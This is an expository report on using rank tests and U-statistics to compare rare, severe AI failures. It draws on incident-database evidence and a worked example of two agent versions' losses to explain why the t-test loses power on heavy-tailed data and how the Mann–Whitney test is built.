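# Rank tests and U-statistics for comparing rare, severe AI failures

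## What rare, severe AI failures look like as data

Rank tests compare two groups of measurements using only the order of the values, not the distances between them. The best known, the Mann–Whitney test, belongs to a wider family of averages called U-statistics, and both date from the 1940s. They matter for AI safety because developers, auditors and regulators often need to know which of two AI systems causes less harm, and the data usually consist of a great many harmless runs and a few harmful ones, perhaps including one loss far larger than the others. The standard tool for comparing two groups, the t-test, uses averages, and a single enormous loss can largely determine an average.

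An incident here is one run or event in which an AI system caused harm. Its severity is the size of that harm, measured as a number, such as dollars lost, or as a grade on an ordered scale. A run that caused no harm has severity zero.

### Evaluations and incident databases

Data on incidents come from two places. In a controlled evaluation, testers run a system through a fixed set of tasks many times, usually in a simulated environment, and record how each run ended. Because they know the number of runs, they can calculate a failure rate, such as 1.6% for eight harmful runs out of 500. They can also give a second system the same tasks. However, they see only failures that occur in the situations they thought to stage, and they can miss rare ones because the number of runs is limited. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs has about a one-in-200 chance of appearing in 500.

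Incident databases start from harm that somebody noticed. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and consists largely of news reports, so it records real harms but has no reliable denominator. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes together how readily people report incidents, how widely the systems are used, and how often use leads to harm. In their worked example, they estimate that chatbots encouraged thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations on the subject grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to a third. These figures are rough, extrapolated from one company's data to the whole industry. On these estimates, chatbots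 were getting safer per conversation, although anyone who saw only the counts would have concluded the opposite.

The count is also uncertain. For the same question, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. These represented between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms, nearly all of them from two entries. A second database, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gave 77 matches. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

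The total number of incidents depends on how "incident" is defined. The OECD's monitor (2025) lists about 17,048 incidents and hazards, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues studied 499 incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). They excluded the OECD monitor because software compiles it and its definition is broader. They also warn that harms that build up slowly, with no single triggering event, seldom reach any of these collections.

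Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 entries added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. At least a dozen concern Kosovo, because Atherton became curious about manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. One incident can also generate many reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) gives 5,499 reports for 1,366 distinct incidents, or about four each. Treating each report as a data point would therefore make the sample about four times larger without adding any incidents.

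### Ten years of autonomous-vehicle incidents

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers all 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025. Of those 128 months, 73 (57%) had no incidents, and none had more than four. By severity, 33 incidents were negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, so 96% were in the two lowest grades.

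Data are zero-inflated when most values are exactly zero and the rest vary over a range of positive values. Dollar losses from individual runs of an AI system are usually zero-inflated in this sense. People who model counts often use the term more strictly, for data with more zeros than chance would produce. By that standard the vehicle months are not zero-inflated, because incidents arriving at random, at a steady average of 0.59 a month, would leave about 56% of months empty.

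The severity grades need more caution. Abraham and colleagues took them from a field that rates national-security impact, and they note that two well-known fatal crashes, one involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and one an Uber test car in 2018, do not count as severe. Such grading decisions can greatly change a total. They weight the four grades 1, 3, 10 and 50, which gives the 75 incidents a total of 180 points. Moving only those two crashes to the top grade would add nearly 100 points, and the two would then account for more than a third of the total.

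California's collision reports provide an independent check, because companies that test autonomous vehicles on the state's roads must report every collision within ten days. From 2019 on, they filed as many as 22 reports in a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to at most 0.199, which is still not statistically distinguishable from zero. Abraham and colleagues also used each series separately to sort the months into phases of risk. The two sortings agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

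The two records diverged after the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, when one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Mandatory reports of Cruise collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, while measured risk in the database rose slightly because press coverage rose. Comparing two systems using such a database could easily end up measuring how much attention each one attracts, and no choice of statistical test will fix that. The methods in the coming sections are much more reliable with data from controlled evaluations.

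### Severity as a grade

Incident databases usually record severity as a grade rather than a dollar figure, and since 2025 a language model has done much of the grading. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each entry of the AI Incident Database in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Negligible includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the lowest grade functions as a zero.

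Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a June 2026 export of the tracker, with 1,498 incidents rated from 0 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had grade 1 and ten had grade 5. Giudici and colleagues stress that the grades have an order, but nothing guarantees that the step from 4 to 5 equals the step from 1 to 2. On a related scale that MIT FutureTech used in a survey of experts, the top grade for financial harm covers everything from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. Averaging such grades makes little sense. Rank tests use only the order of the grades, which is a reason to consider them apart from any gain in accuracy.

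The grades also contain errors. Mylius (2025), who built the original tool, found in spot checks reported in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that it differed from a human rater by one or two points on roughly 20% of incidents. According to the tracker's current page, its grades agree with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but the supporting study has not yet been published. With ten incidents at the top grade, a few misjudgements could change conclusions about the most severe incidents.

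### How heavy is the tail?

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few very large values make up much of the total. The standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α for any x above the minimum loss m. The smaller the exponent α, the heavier the tail. When α is 2 or less, the variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too, so the average of the recorded losses doesn't converge as more losses are recorded.

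The evidence for AI is thin. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see signs of a thickening tail in the shift from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. Their group is led by an AI insurance company, and they cite examples and do not fit a curve to losses. Claims records do not yet help much. Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Risk Is Rising Fast* reports that insurers have clearly confirmed only a limited number of AI-related losses, partly because AI's role is hard to prove.

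The losses in the incident titles that Atherton lists range from about $2,000 taken with a cloned voice in India to nearly $1 million in a cryptocurrency scam aimed at a Canadian pensioner. Another entry concerns scam networks with $75 million in proceeds. We can learn little from these figures about the true distribution of losses, because newspapers rarely cover a loss of $20 and AI was only one of the networks' tools.

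Cyber risk is the nearest field with proper loss data, and its losses have very heavy tails. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), a fitted curve has a median loss of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million, so more than nine in ten events cost less than the mean. About 0.17% of events cost over $1 billion. For the number of records exposed in hacking breaches, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) estimates the tail exponent α at 0.3 to 0.4 since 2015. At that exponent, a breach ten times larger is only two to two and a half times rarer. The very largest breaches are smaller than a pure Pareto curve predicts, though, and two alternatives that bend downwards fit equally well, only one of which has a maximum breach size.

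Heavy tails are therefore a sensible working assumption for AI losses, though the assumption comes mostly from a neighbouring field. Any precise value for the tail exponent is currently a guess.

### Two versions of an agent

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A company has two versions, A and B, of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The company runs each version ten times in each of the same 50 scenarios, for a total of 500 runs per version, and records the money lost in every run.

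| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful runs | 8 (1.6%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| Losses in harmful runs | $20, 40, 60, 90, 150, 300, 700, 9,000 | $50, 200 |
| Total loss | $10,360 | $250 |
| Mean loss per run | $20.72 | $0.50 |

Whether B is safer than A depends in large part on whether "safer" means fewer incidents or less money lost. B had a quarter as many incidents and lost about a fortieth as much money, but a single run accounts for 87% of A's losses. If that run had ended harmlessly, A's mean loss would have been $2.72. The typical incident is no worse in A, where the median loss among harmful runs is $120, compared with $125 in B.

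We assume for now that the runs are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Ten runs in one scenario may well share a cause, so we will have to drop this assumption when we discuss clustering.

A statistical test starts by assuming that there is no difference, which is called the null hypothesis. Here the null hypothesis is that A and B produce losses in exactly the same pattern, and that the gap between eight incidents and two is luck. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least this far out of line with the null hypothesis if the null hypothesis were true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Abraham and colleagues fitted a straight line to their monthly vehicle incidents and got a slight upward slope with a p-value of 0.775. If there were no trend, slopes at least that steep, up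 or down, would appear more than three times in four. When they weighted each incident by severity, the p-value fell to 0.078.

By convention, researchers report a difference when the p-value is below 0.05, so neither slope would qualify. This threshold is meant to keep the type I error rate (how often researchers would report a difference when there is none) at 5%. Whether it does depends on the test's assumptions, which are less likely to hold for data with few incidents and a heavy tail.

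A confidence interval expresses uncertainty as a range. For A's incident rate of 1.6%, an exact 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 3.1%. The 95% means that if the company repeated the whole evaluation many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Power is how often a test detects a real difference. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which means missing one real difference in five. A large p-value from a test with low power is therefore poor evidence that two systems are equally safe. Power grows with the size of the difference and the amount of data. It also depends on the test, so two tests with the same type I error rate can differ widely in power on the same thousand runs.

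## Why the t-test loses power when a few losses are very large

The t-test takes the difference between two averages and divides it by an estimate of how much that difference would vary if someone repeated the whole evaluation. Welch's version, which allows the two groups to differ in spread, uses the formula

t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(s²_A/n_A + s²_B/n_B)

where n is the number of runs in a group and s² is its sample variance: the squared distances of the losses from their mean, added up and divided by n − 1. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, and the whole denominator is the standard error. In large enough samples, if the true means are equal, t approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution and falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. A test that gives a p-value below the 0.05 threshold rejects the null hypothesis.

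In the running example, the mean loss is $20.72 for version A and $0.50 for version B, with standard deviations of about $404 and $9. The difference in means is $20.22 and its standard error is $18.07, so t is 1.12 and the p-value is 0.26. The t-test is far from rejecting equal means, even though version A's mean loss is about forty times version B's.

### How one loss cancels itself out

A bigger loss in A does not necessarily strengthen the t-test's evidence against A. We can see this by replacing the $9,000 loss with other amounts and leaving everything else unchanged.

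| $9,000 loss replaced by | Difference in means | Standard error | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.22 | $1.62 | 1.37 | 0.17 |
| $600 | $3.42 | $2.01 | 1.70 | 0.09 |
| $9,000 (actual) | $20.22 | $18.07 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
| $90,000 | $182.22 | $180.00 | 1.01 | 0.31 |

The t-test gives stronger evidence against A if the worst incident never happened than if it cost $9,000, and the evidence is weaker still if it cost $90,000. The t-statistic is highest when this loss is about $600, and even then it does not exceed 1.70.

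The t-test loses power because a very large loss increases both the difference in means and its standard error. Suppose A has n runs, one of which loses M while the rest lose nothing, and B loses nothing. The difference in means is M/n. A's sample variance is M²/n, so the standard error is √(M²/n²), which is also M/n. Their ratio, t, is therefore 1 whatever the size of M. In real data the other losses move t away from 1, but their influence shrinks as M grows. The $9,000 run makes up over 99% of A's sum of squares, so t is already close to 1. A t of 1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.32.

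The same algebra with k equally large losses in A and none in B gives a t of roughly √k. Four such losses are therefore enough to pass 1.96. (Even that is weaker evidence than it looks. Four losses that fell at random between two equal groups would all land in the same one about one time in eight.)

### Rejecting too rarely

A test is valid if its type I error rate is no higher than the chosen level, but a valid test can still have almost no power. This usually happens to the t-test when the two groups are equal in size and share a heavy tail. The largest loss pulls t towards +1 or −1, depending on which group contains it, so t rarely goes beyond ±1.96 whether or not there is a real difference.

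Wei, Zelditch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Basic A/B testing*, measured this in simulations for LinkedIn, where revenue data have much the same shape as losses from AI incidents. They drew both groups from the same distribution, so every rejection was a mistake, and tested at the 5% level. With log-normal data (data whose logarithms follow a normal distribution), the t-test rejected 0.15% of the time at a sample size of 50 and 0.4% at 200. With positive Cauchy data, whose tail exponent α is 1 and whose mean is therefore infinite, the rates were 2.2% and 2.0%. The log-normal has a finite mean and variance, but its rates were further below 5% because a widely spread log-normal can let one value dominate a sample of any practical size.

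The t-test's power fell along with its type I error rate. When Wei and colleagues set half the values to zero, used a sample size of 200 and introduced the largest difference they tried, the t-test detected it in 1.1% of log-normal samples and 4.8% of Cauchy samples. Both rates are lower than the 5% expected from declaring a difference at random one time in twenty. In a real experiment with marketing emails, where over 95% of recipients generated no value, the t-test gave a p-value of 0.249 and a rank-based test gave one below 0.001. This fits the pattern in the simulations, but only the simulations can show whether a test missed a real difference, because the true difference in the email experiment is unknown.

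Collecting more data helps less than one would hope. Cai, Hu and Zhu (2023), in *Global Rank Sum Test*, note that earlier research recommended around 100 observations, but in Tencent's advertising business the average purchase value per user still departs visibly from a normal curve with 10 million users. They also simulated experiments with 100,000 users in each group, log-normal values and no true difference. At the 5% level, the t-test rejected between 0.5% and 4.4% of the time, depending mainly on the spread of the values. When they raised every value in one group by 20% in the most extreme of these settings, the t-test detected the difference in about 1% of experiments.

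In the extreme setting, the theoretical mean is more than 40 billion times the median. At the mildest spread the ratio is 90, and the t-test rejected 3.7% to 4.4% of the time, which is close to the correct rate. The fitted curve for cyber losses in the previous section has a ratio of about 156. The t-test might be adequate for 100,000 losses of that kind, but that doesn't mean it is adequate for an AI evaluation with eight incidents.

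Cai and colleagues explain the slow improvement with the Berry–Esseen theorem, by which the distribution of an average of n outcomes differs from the normal curve by at most Cρ/(σ³√n). Here σ is the standard deviation, ρ is the average cubed size of the outcomes and C is a constant. For a loss of fixed size that occurs with a small probability p, this bound is roughly C/√(np), so it depends on the expected number of incidents, np, and not on the number of harmless runs. In the running example, the effective sample size for judging the normal approximation is therefore about eight for A and two for B, and the differences in severity make the approximation worse.

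### Rejecting too often

Skewed data can also make the t-test invalid. Suppose a company has 5,000 runs of an old version and only 50 of a new one, and that both versions lose $1,000 in 2% of runs. In 36% of such comparisons, the new version will have no losses in its 50 runs, so its sample mean and variance will both be zero. The standard error then comes entirely from the old version and is about $2, while the means differ by about $20. So t is about 10, the p-value is practically zero, and the company would wrongly conclude that the new version is safer. The type I error rate is therefore at least 36%.

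A sample that misses the rare large losses has a low mean and a low variance, so the t-test underestimates the error in a mean that is already too low. When two groups of equal size come from the same distribution, this affects both and largely cancels. When the groups are unequal, the smaller one contributes most of the error and nothing offsets it. A new system with little testing is often compared with an old one that has had a lot, and the bias then favours the new system.

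Even with equal group sizes, the t-test can mislead when the loss distributions differ in shape. If one agent loses $10 in a tenth of its runs and another loses $1,000 in one run out of 1,000, both lose $1 per run on average. If each agent runs 500 times, the second has a 61% chance of showing no losses. The t-test will then almost certainly indicate, wrongly, that the first agent has the higher mean loss.

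### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no test of the mean can avoid these errors unless something is known in advance about the tails. If a test keeps its type I error rate at or below 5% for every distribution with a finite mean, its power is at most 5% against every alternative, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

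We can prove this with the running example. Suppose the true mean losses are $20.72 for A and $0.50 for B, and that some valid test detects the difference with probability π. Now suppose a third version, B*, behaves exactly like B except that each run has a one-in-a-million chance of losing about $20.2 million. That chance adds about $20.22 to the mean, so B* has the same mean loss as A and the null hypothesis of equal means is true. But only 0.05% of 500-run evaluations of B* will contain the giant loss. In the other 99.95%, the data look exactly as they would for B, so the test must reject with a probability of at least 0.9995π. Since the test is valid, this probability can't exceed 5%, so π can't exceed 5.0025%.

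If the giant loss has probability ε in each of n runs, then (1 − ε)ⁿπ ≤ 0.05. As the loss is made rarer and larger, ε approaches zero and the bound becomes π ≤ 0.05. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) uses the same construction to show that no scheme for rewarding evidence about a mean can avoid this problem, even with unlimited rewards.

B* has a finite variance, and even a largest possible loss. Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, points out that the impossibility holds even if every moment of the outcome (the average of its square, its cube and so on) is finite. A valid and useful test needs a limit that the tester knows beforehand. This could be a maximum outcome, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that a finite confidence interval requires one if it makes no other assumptions about the distribution.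 *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) relies instead on a known upper limit on the variance or a similar quantity. For an AI agent, the most credible limit is probably physical or contractual, such as a payment system's block on transfers above $10,000.

Even then, the cap has to be fairly low. A $10,000 loss with a 0.6% chance per run would add $60 to the mean, but about one time in twenty it would not occur in 500 runs. A $10,000 cap is therefore not enough to establish that B's mean loss is below the $20.72 observed for A.

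Losses can't be less than zero, which makes it possible to put a lower limit on their mean, though not an upper one, without assuming how large they can get. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) proves that several tests of whether the mean of non-negative outcomes exceeds a threshold c are valid without that assumption. One of them multiplies 1/(1 − λ + λx/c) across runs, where x is the loss in each run, and takes the smallest product over all λ from 0 to 1 as the p-value. Applied to A's 500 losses, this test gives a 95% lower limit of just over $2 on the mean loss per run. That is a tenth of the observed average, but it is valid however heavy the tail is, provided the runs are independent.

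Without further restrictions, no finite sample of non-negative outcomes yields a useful upper bound on their mean (Chen, 2023, *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*). An evaluation can therefore show that a system's average loss is high, but not that it is low, or lower than another system's, unless someone can justify a limit on how large a loss could be.

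### When the t-test is the right choice

The t-test still works well with large samples and moderate skew. *Cramér-type moderate deviations for Studentized two-sample U-statistics with applications* (2014) describes it as highly robust when the outcomes have only a finite third or fourth moment (the average of their cube or fourth power). For a Pareto tail, this requires an exponent α above 3 or 4, respectively.

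When α is below 3, the normal approximation to t improves very slowly as the sample grows. Müller shows that for α between 2 and 3, its error shrinks no faster than n to the power −(α/2 − 1). At an α of 2.2, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite and t doesn't approach a normal distribution at all. *On the T-test* (2020) argues that finite variance, which textbooks often treat as the only requirement, is too weak a requirement and that relying on it can mislead even in large samples. This criticism is compatible with the textbook condition, because moment conditions only describe what happens eventually. A log-normal distribution satisfies all such conditions, yet the t-test can still fail on it at 100,000 observations.

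The stronger argument for the t-test is that it compares means. If a company plans to run an agent a million times and must pay for the damage, its expected bill is a million times the mean loss. The $9,000 run is then the most important observation, and a method that plays it down is not testing the mean. On this view, a p-value of 0.26 is uncomfortable but fair, because 500 runs provide little information about an average that depends on one of them. But the t-test is a poor way to find out whether two systems differ at all, which is a much easier question than whether their means differ.

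### Remedies that start from the mean

Several modified versions of the t-test still use the loss amounts. Their results on the running example vary a good deal, partly because most of them test something other than a difference in mean loss.

| Method | Quantity compared | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch t-test | Mean loss | 1.12 | 0.26 |
| Permutation test | Mean loss | – | 0.09 |
| Losses capped at $1,000 | Mean capped loss | 1.64 | 0.10 |
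| Losses capped at $100 | Mean capped loss | 1.80 | 0.07 |
| Logarithm of 1 + loss in dollars | Mean logarithm | 1.93 | 0.054 |
| Logarithm of 1 + loss in thousands of dollars | Mean logarithm | 1.34 | 0.18 |

A permutation test keeps the difference in means but calculates the p-value from the data instead of from the normal curve. If A's and B's losses come from the same distribution, the labels are arbitrary, so the tester reassigns them at random many times, keeping 500 runs in each group, and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of reassignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

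Only the ten harmful runs affect the difference, and each is about equally likely to land in either group. One group must receive the $9,000 loss. The difference is then at least as large as the observed one only if the losses in the other group add up to $250 or less. This happens in 46 of the 512 ways to divide the remaining nine losses, a probability of about 0.09.

The size of the largest loss has no effect on that count. If it were $90,000, the p-value would still be 0.09. If it were zero, the p-value would be 0.18, so the largest incident only halves the p-value, by falling in A rather than B. A one-sided test, which checks only whether A is worse, gives about 0.045. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, which is a good reason to choose the direction of a test before seeing the results.

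The permutation test is exactly valid for the null hypothesis that both agents have the same pattern of losses, however heavy the tail and however unequal the group sizes. The Bahadur–Savage theorem doesn't rule this out because that hypothesis is narrower than equal means. But a rejection shows only that the patterns differ. For the two agents that both lose $1 per run on average, one through frequent losses and the other through rare ones, the permutation test would reject in the same 61% of evaluations as the t-test. Those rejections would be correct about the pattern of losses, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the means differ.

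Müller's own remedy stays closest to the original question because it still tests the mean. It treats the eight largest observations as draws from a roughly Pareto tail, applies the normal approximation to the average of the rest, and combines the two. In his simulations, which included comparisons of two means, it kept the type I error rate much nearer its target than existing methods did. It requires at least 50 independent observations and a finite variance, which would rule out tails as heavy as those estimated for data breaches. For version A, the eight largest observations are all the incidents and the rest are zeros, so the method is better suited to an evaluation with hundreds of harmful runs. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to imitate a new evaluation, is also unreliable here. Müller proves that it is no more accurate than the ordinary t-test when α is between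 2 and 3.

Capping, also called winsorizing, replaces every loss above a chosen limit with the limit itself. With a cap of $1,000, the $9,000 loss becomes $1,000 and t rises to 1.64. Lower caps raise t further. As the cap approaches zero, the test becomes a comparison of incident rates and t approaches 1.91, though the normal approximation is poor with only ten incidents. A capped mean is useful to, say, an insurer whose policy pays at most $1,000 per incident, but it leaves out how far losses exceed the cap, which matters most to anyone worried about catastrophes. The cap also has to be fixed in advance, because a tester who tries several can pick the one with the smallest p-value.

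Trimming, which discards a fixed share of the most extreme values, is worse on data like these. Trimming the top 2% of runs removes ten runs from each group, including every incident in both versions. Trimming the top 1% leaves A with losses of $20, $40 and $60 and B with none.

A logarithm compresses large values, so an increase from $100 to $1,000 counts as much as one from $1,000 to $10,000. Since zero has no logarithm, analysts usually add 1 to every loss first. This makes the p-value depend on the unit of measurement. It is 0.054 when losses are in dollars and 0.18 when they are in thousands of dollars. The transformation also changes which system looks worse. The agent that loses $10 in a tenth of its runs has a mean logarithm about 35 times that of the agent that loses $1,000 once in 1,000 runs, although they lose the same amount on average. Since the mean logarithm already doesn't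 measure total harm, analysts might drop the amounts and use only their order, which is the same in any unit.

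## How U-statistics and the Mann–Whitney test are built

The Mann–Whitney test compares every run of one system with every run of the other and counts how often the first did worse. The count depends only on the order of the losses. Dividing it by the number of comparisons gives an average over pairs of runs. *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (Hoeffding, 1948) describes how such averages behave in large samples. The same theory covers the difference in means used by the t-test, so it shows exactly where the two tests differ.

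### Averages over pairs

A U-statistic starts from a function called the kernel, which takes a small, fixed number of observations and returns a number. The U-statistic is the average of the kernel over every possible selection of that many observations. For a kernel h that takes two observations and gives the same value in either order, the formula is

U = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ h(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs with i < j. The ordinary mean is the simplest case, with a kernel h(x) = x that takes one observation. The sample variance has the kernel (x − y)²/2, and Gini's mean difference, another measure of spread, has the kernel |x − y|.

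In the running example, version A's 500 runs form 124,750 pairs. Averaging (x − y)²/2 over them gives about 163,000, the same variance as the usual formula. The $9,000 run is in only 499 of the pairs, but those pairs contribute 99% of the variance. They contribute 87% of Gini's mean difference, which is $41.40. This share is smaller because Gini's mean difference averages |x − y| without squaring it.

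The U stands for "unbiased". If θ is the kernel's average value over all possible data, then each pair gives θ on average, and so does the mean over all pairs. A single pair is also unbiased, as is the mean of 250 pairs with no runs in common, but using every pair is better. *Lecture 7* (Duchi, Han and Wu, 2019) explains that when runs are independent, their order contains no information about θ. Averaging over all pairs removes the effect of that order, which can only reduce the expected error. *U-Statistics* (Ferguson, 2005) shows that if the range of possible distributions is wide enough, no other unbiased estimator has a smaller variance.

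### Why the average is approximately normal

The 124,750 pairs are not independent, because each run appears in 499 of them. Hoeffding dealt with this by approximating the U-statistic with a sum that has one term per run, a step now known as projection. Let h₁(x) be the kernel's average value when one observation is fixed at x and the other varies at random. Each run appears in a share 2/n of the pairs, so

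U − θ ≈ (2/n) × Σ (h₁(xᵢ) − θ)

The terms on the right are independent, so their sum approaches a normal distribution as n grows. If σ₁² is the variance of h₁ across runs, the variance of U is approximately 4σ₁²/n, or m²σ₁²/n for a kernel that takes m observations. Precision therefore depends on the number of runs, not the much larger number of pairs, and on how much the kernel's average value varies from run to run. The approximation leaves out effects specific to particular pairs, whose contribution to the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

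Hoeffding's only condition is that the square of the kernel has a finite average. If σ₁² is zero, however, the leading term vanishes and the limit is no longer a useful normal curve. For losses with a Pareto tail, the mean meets the condition when the exponent α is above 2, but the sample variance needs an α above 4, so the t-test's denominator is harder to estimate well than its numerator.

When there are two groups, the kernel can take one observation from each, and the U-statistic averages it over all n_A × n_B pairs. Its variance is then approximately

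σ²_A/n_A + σ²_B/n_B

Here σ²_A is the variance, across A's runs, of the kernel's average over all possible runs of B, and σ²_B is the same with A and B swapped.

### The same average with different kernels

With the kernel x − y, the two-sample U-statistic is the difference in means. Then σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances of the losses, and the formula above is the square of the denominator in Welch's t-test. The t-test thus compares a U-statistic with its standard error, as the Mann–Whitney test does, so using a U-statistic does not by itself protect against heavy tails.

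A kernel with a bounded range limits how much one extreme loss can affect the average. The Mann–Whitney kernel is 1 if the loss from A is larger, 0 if the loss from B is larger and ½ if they are equal. The running example has 250,000 pairs, and the $9,000 run belongs to 500 of them. With the kernel x − y, those 500 pairs contribute $18 of the $20.22 difference in means. With the Mann–Whitney kernel, they can contribute at most 0.002 to an average that lies between 0 and 1, whether the run cost $9,000 or $9 million.

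Because the kernel is known in advance to lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's condition holds for any distribution of losses, even one with an infinite mean, and the Bahadur–Savage theorem is not an obstacle. However, the test no longer measures losses in dollars.

Wei and colleagues describe a family of kernels between these two extremes. They apply an increasing function to x − y, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−(x−y)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A large difference counts for more than a small one, but only up to a limit. The choice of unit matters again. If losses are in dollars, a $10 difference gives 0.99995, almost the same as the 1 given by the Mann–Whitney kernel. If they are in thousands of dollars, the same difference gives 0.5025, barely more than the 0.5 for a tie. An analyst who uses such a kernel has to decide beforehand what size of difference should count as large.

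### The Mann–Whitney test on eight losses

Suppose systems A and B each cause four incidents, with losses of $30, $80, $200 and $5,000 for A and $10, $20, $50 and $100 for B. The table compares each of A's losses with each of B's and has a 1 wherever A's is larger.

| | B: $10 | B: $20 | B: $50 | B: $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A: $80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A: $200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
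| A: $5,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The test statistic, also called U, is the total of 13 out of a possible 16. (This U is a count. Dividing it by 16 gives the U-statistic in Hoeffding's sense.)

Ranks give the same number with less work. Ranking all eight losses together from smallest to largest gives A's losses the ranks 3, 5, 7 and 8, which add up to 23. Then

U = R_A − n_A(n_A + 1)/2 = 23 − 10 = 13

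where R_A is A's rank sum. Oku (2026), in *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation*, gives a simple reason for the subtraction. A loss's rank among all eight, minus its rank within its own group, is the number of losses in the other group that lie below it. The $5,000 loss ranks eighth overall and fourth within A, so it exceeds four of B's losses. The amount subtracted, 10, is the sum of the ranks 1 to 4 within A.

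The p-value comes from the permutation test described in the previous section, applied to ranks instead of dollars. Under the null hypothesis, each of the 70 ways to give four of the eight ranks to A is equally likely. One gives a U of 16, one gives 15, two give 14 and three give 13. So seven of the 70 are at least as unfavourable to A as the actual result, and the one-sided p-value is 0.10. Counting equally extreme results in the other direction doubles it to 0.20.

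If there are no ties, the ranks in a comparison of four losses against four are always 1 to 8, so one table of p-values works for every such comparison. *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger* (Mann and Whitney, 1947) gives such tables for groups of up to eight, calculated with a recurrence. To derive the recurrence, consider the largest loss. If it belongs to A, it adds one to U for each of B's losses, and if it belongs to B, it adds nothing. Removing it leaves the same problem with one fewer loss.

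Statisticians usually use the normal approximation for large samples because there are too many assignments to list. Two groups of 500, for example, have about 10^299. If the two systems have the same distribution of losses and there are no ties, U has mean n_A n_B/2 and variance n_A n_B(N + 1)/12, where N is the total number of observations. Oku explains this variance as that of the sum of n_A ranks drawn at random, without replacement, from 1 to N.

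Hoeffding's theory gives almost the same variance. For the Mann–Whitney kernel, h₁(x) is the probability that a random loss from B is below x. If A and B have the same continuous distribution, this probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when x is drawn from A, so its variance is 1/12. The approximate variance of U is therefore n_A n_B N/12, while the exact variance has N + 1 in place of N. Under the null hypothesis, neither formula depends on the shape of the loss distribution, so both apply however heavy the tail is.

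For the eight losses, the mean is 8 and the variance 12, so U is 1.44 standard deviations above its mean and the approximate p-value is 0.15. Analysts often move U half a point towards its mean, because the normal curve is continuous and U moves in whole steps. This gives a p-value of 0.19, close to the exact 0.20. Mann and Whitney considered the distribution of U almost normal once each group had eight observations. The approximation is less certain for very small p-values. A theorem in *Cramér-type moderate deviation for double index permutation statistics* (2026) bounds its relative error only up to n^(1/6) standard deviations from the mean, where n is the size of the smaller group. If that group has 500 runs, the limit is about 2.8 standard deviations, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.005.

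### Ties

Mann and Whitney assumed continuous data, in which ties never occur. AI losses have many ties because most runs lose exactly zero. The standard solution is to give each tied observation the average of the ranks the tied group occupies, called the midrank. Suppose A's $30 loss and B's losses of $10 and $20 had all been zero. The three zeros would occupy ranks 1, 2 and 3, so each would get rank 2. A's rank sum would be 22 and U would be 12. Counting pairs gives the same U if each tie counts as ½.

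Midranks leave the sum of all the ranks unchanged but bring them closer together, which reduces the variance of U. The corrected formula is

variance of U = (n_A n_B / 12) × [N + 1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(N(N − 1))]

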